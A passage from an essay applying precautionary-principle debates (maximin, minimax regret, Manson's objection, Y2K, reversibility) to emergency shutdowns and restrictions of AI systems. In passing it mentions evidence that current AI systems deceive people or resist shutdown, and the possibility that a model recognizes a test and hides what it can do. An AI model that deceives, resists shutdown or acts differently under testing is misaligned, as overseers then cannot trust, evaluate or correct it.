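Rules that ignore probabilities can also lead to different conclusions about which option is the cautious one. In an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying. Adding a chemical might save it, might fail, or might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway. Losing the lake counts as 12 units of harm, and the chemical does 5 units of harm to animals that drink the water. Under maximin, the chemical should not be added, because the worst case would be 17 instead of 12. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares how much worse each option could turn out than the alternative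 and selects the one with the smaller gap. Under that rule the chemical should be added, since a needless treatment would do 5 units of avoidable harm, while failing to treat a curable lake would do 7 (12 minus 5). The same problem arises with an AI shutdown that might not work.

### When the argument proves too much

No one can estimate a probability as small as 1 in 400,000 for an unprecedented event, so supporters of a measure have to guess. If they guess 1 in 1,000, halving the risk to humanity would justify losing up to 4 million lives. Someone else could guess 1 in a million, which would not justify losing even 10,000, and no experiment would show who was right. An official could use such a guess to defend almost any emergency power. Rendall quotes Nordhaus, who feared that accepting the dismal theorem would leave people to "drown in a sea of anxiety".

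The philosopher Neil Manson makes a more damaging objection, which Turner and Hartzell (2004) describe in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. He objects to any principle that requires precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He compares such a principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they might otherwise suffer forever. The usual reply to the wager is that a different god might punish people for believing on those grounds. Precautions could likewise lead to catastrophe. In Manson's example, cuts in greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, which brings militarist governments to power and ends in nuclear war. Because this is possible, the principle would forbid cutting emissions as well as failing to cut them.

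For AI, the danger that a response could be catastrophic is more than a debating point. A country that attacked another's data centres to stop a dangerous system could start a war. If q is the probability that a measure sets off a second catastrophe, and M is the loss from it, the measure is worthwhile only if

p × e × L > C + q × M

Suppose the AI catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the measure would halve the risk, saving 4 million lives on average. If the measure could also start a war that kills 2 billion people, it does net harm when the chance of such a war exceeds 1 in 500, even if it kills no one in any other way. Counting only the deaths that a shutdown is certain to cause would leave out the risk of war. The extreme options that RAND examined, such as an electromagnetic pulse, therefore need much stronger justification than their visible harms suggest.

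Even when the threat of ruin is real, Taleb and colleagues prefer to remove the activity that creates it, because adding something new to fight it may introduce new systemic risks. By this reasoning, halting a dangerous training run is safer than releasing a second AI system to hunt down the first. Gruetzemacher lists AI countermeasures among the mildest responses to a hostile system, alongside closer monitoring. AI countermeasures may do little direct harm, but one that nobody fully understands doesn't belong among the mildest responses.

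False alarms do more harm when the stakes are catastrophic. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real emergency later, and one needless shutdown makes people slightly less cooperative, so that the later response averts 49% of the loss instead of 50%. That drop would cause 80,000 more deaths on average, eight times as many as the shutdown itself. Adding them to C raises the break-even probability from 1 in 400,000 to about 1 in 44,000. The one-point drop is an invented figure, and research on tornado warnings shows that such effects are hard to measure. A well-run false alarm might even improve the next response by giving people practice.

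### Replies to the critics

Rendall answers Manson by treating the loss as finite. If human extinction were infinitely bad, any action with the slightest chance of causing it would be infinitely bad too, and nobody could choose between them. If the loss is enormous but finite, actions can be compared by how likely they are to cause it. Cutting emissions and raising them could both end in disaster, but raising them is much more likely to. Scientists also understand why higher concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous, whereas the route from emissions cuts to nuclear war is speculative.

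This reply is helpful for AI, but it requires an argument that the measure lowers the total risk. Evidence that current systems deceive people or resist shutdown makes loss of control more than a bare possibility, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is or whether a particular measure would prevent one. Competition between countries and attacks on infrastructure are also familiar routes to disaster, so a supporter of drastic action can't dismiss them as speculation.

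Requiring a threat to be realistic excludes the wildest scenarios, but Turner and Hartzell point out that a standard of evidence that is too low makes every activity a threat, while one that is too high stops the principle from applying to the uncertain cases it was meant for. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) gives mathematical proofs of how difficult it is to combine such a principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. A catastrophe principle can require officials to take an unproven danger seriously, but they still have to compare measures.

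The critics' objections are also much weaker against mild measures. For example, it is hard to think of a plausible way that isolating an unreleased system could cause a catastrophe. Relying on guesswork becomes dangerous when a measure would certainly kill many people and nothing else supports it.

### When successful prevention looks like overreaction

A precaution that works can make the hazard look imaginary. Before 2000, many computers stored years as two digits and might have read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax, while programmers replied that the repairs had prevented failures.

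The lack of serious trouble when the date changed to 2000 doesn't show whether the Y2K preparations were necessary. Suppose officials think a hazard is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and take a measure that would stop a real one 95% of the time. If nothing then happens, the probability that the hazard was real falls only from 50% to 49%. Places that took few precautions are more informative. Italy and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and also had little trouble. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but both countries could use software that suppliers had already repaired, and many smaller organizations could wait for a fault and then fix it.

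Some faults did get through. In Sheffield, a date error in a hospital computer gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, and the hospital took months to notice. Fixing minor systems only after they failed may have been sensible, but it would have been a bad policy for systems whose errors nobody could see or undo.

The same problem would arise if officials shut down an AI system and nothing happened. Critics would call the shutdown needless, and they might be right. If officials kept a copy of the model, researchers could test it in isolation to find out whether it could have done what officials feared. But if the model could recognize the test, a failure to reproduce the danger would be only limited evidence that the model was safe.

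Collections of famous overreactions can also mislead, because they leave out disasters caused by delay. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time they had it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Suppose that 95 of 100 alarms are false, and that responding to each false alarm kills 10 people. The other five are real, but officials respond too late and each kills 1,000 people. Needless action is the more common mistake, but it kills 950 people, while delay kills 5,000.

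When harms have fat tails, even a complete list of past cases is an unreliable guide to the worst one. Taleb and colleagues note that economic data from the 1980s onwards looked so stable that economists spoke of a "great moderation", until the financial crash of 2008. Similarly, a hundred AI alarms in which the AI did no harm would show little about the worst possible one, though they could show a great deal about the harm done by the responses. Evidence that frail patients die when staff move them in a hurry, or that an untested generator fails, remains good evidence however large the hazard is. But the inference that officials probably exaggerate the danger doesn't carry over to catastrophic AI risk.

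### Which part of the lesson survives

How much of the lesson applies to an AI incident depends on whether the harm is bounded and whether officials can reverse the response before it does much damage.

| | Reversible response | Irreversible response |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded harm** | Pausing a hospital model for a day. The lesson applies in full: compare the measure with milder ones and use a fallback. | Deleting the only copy of a faulty companion model. The lesson applies most strongly: restrict access first, and delete only on good evidence. |
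| **Possibly catastrophic harm** | Isolating an unreleased model. Past overreactions are a poor reason to wait, but the isolation still needs a review date. | Shutting down a continent's electricity. Evidence about the harm of responses is essential, and officials must compare the catastrophic risks on both sides. |

Reversibility is a matter of degree. A company can switch a hospital model back on, but that won't undo any deaths that occurred while it was off. A measure may also become less reversible the longer it lasts, as when food supplies run out during a long power cut. Officials should therefore treat a measure as reversible only while they could end it with little lasting harm.

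Decision-makers may not know at first whether the harm from an AI system is bounded, as in the dispute over Fable 5. A short, reversible restriction is reasonable while experts find out whether the danger can spread, copy itself or resist correction. If they find that it can't, the restriction should end unless it passes the ordinary break-even calculation.

A government can impose such a restriction only if it has prepared for it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that an unprepared government may have to choose between a crackdown and accepting the danger. Agreed tests, reporting rules and fallbacks would be useful in all four classes, and officials can put them in place before anyone agrees on how likely a catastrophe is.
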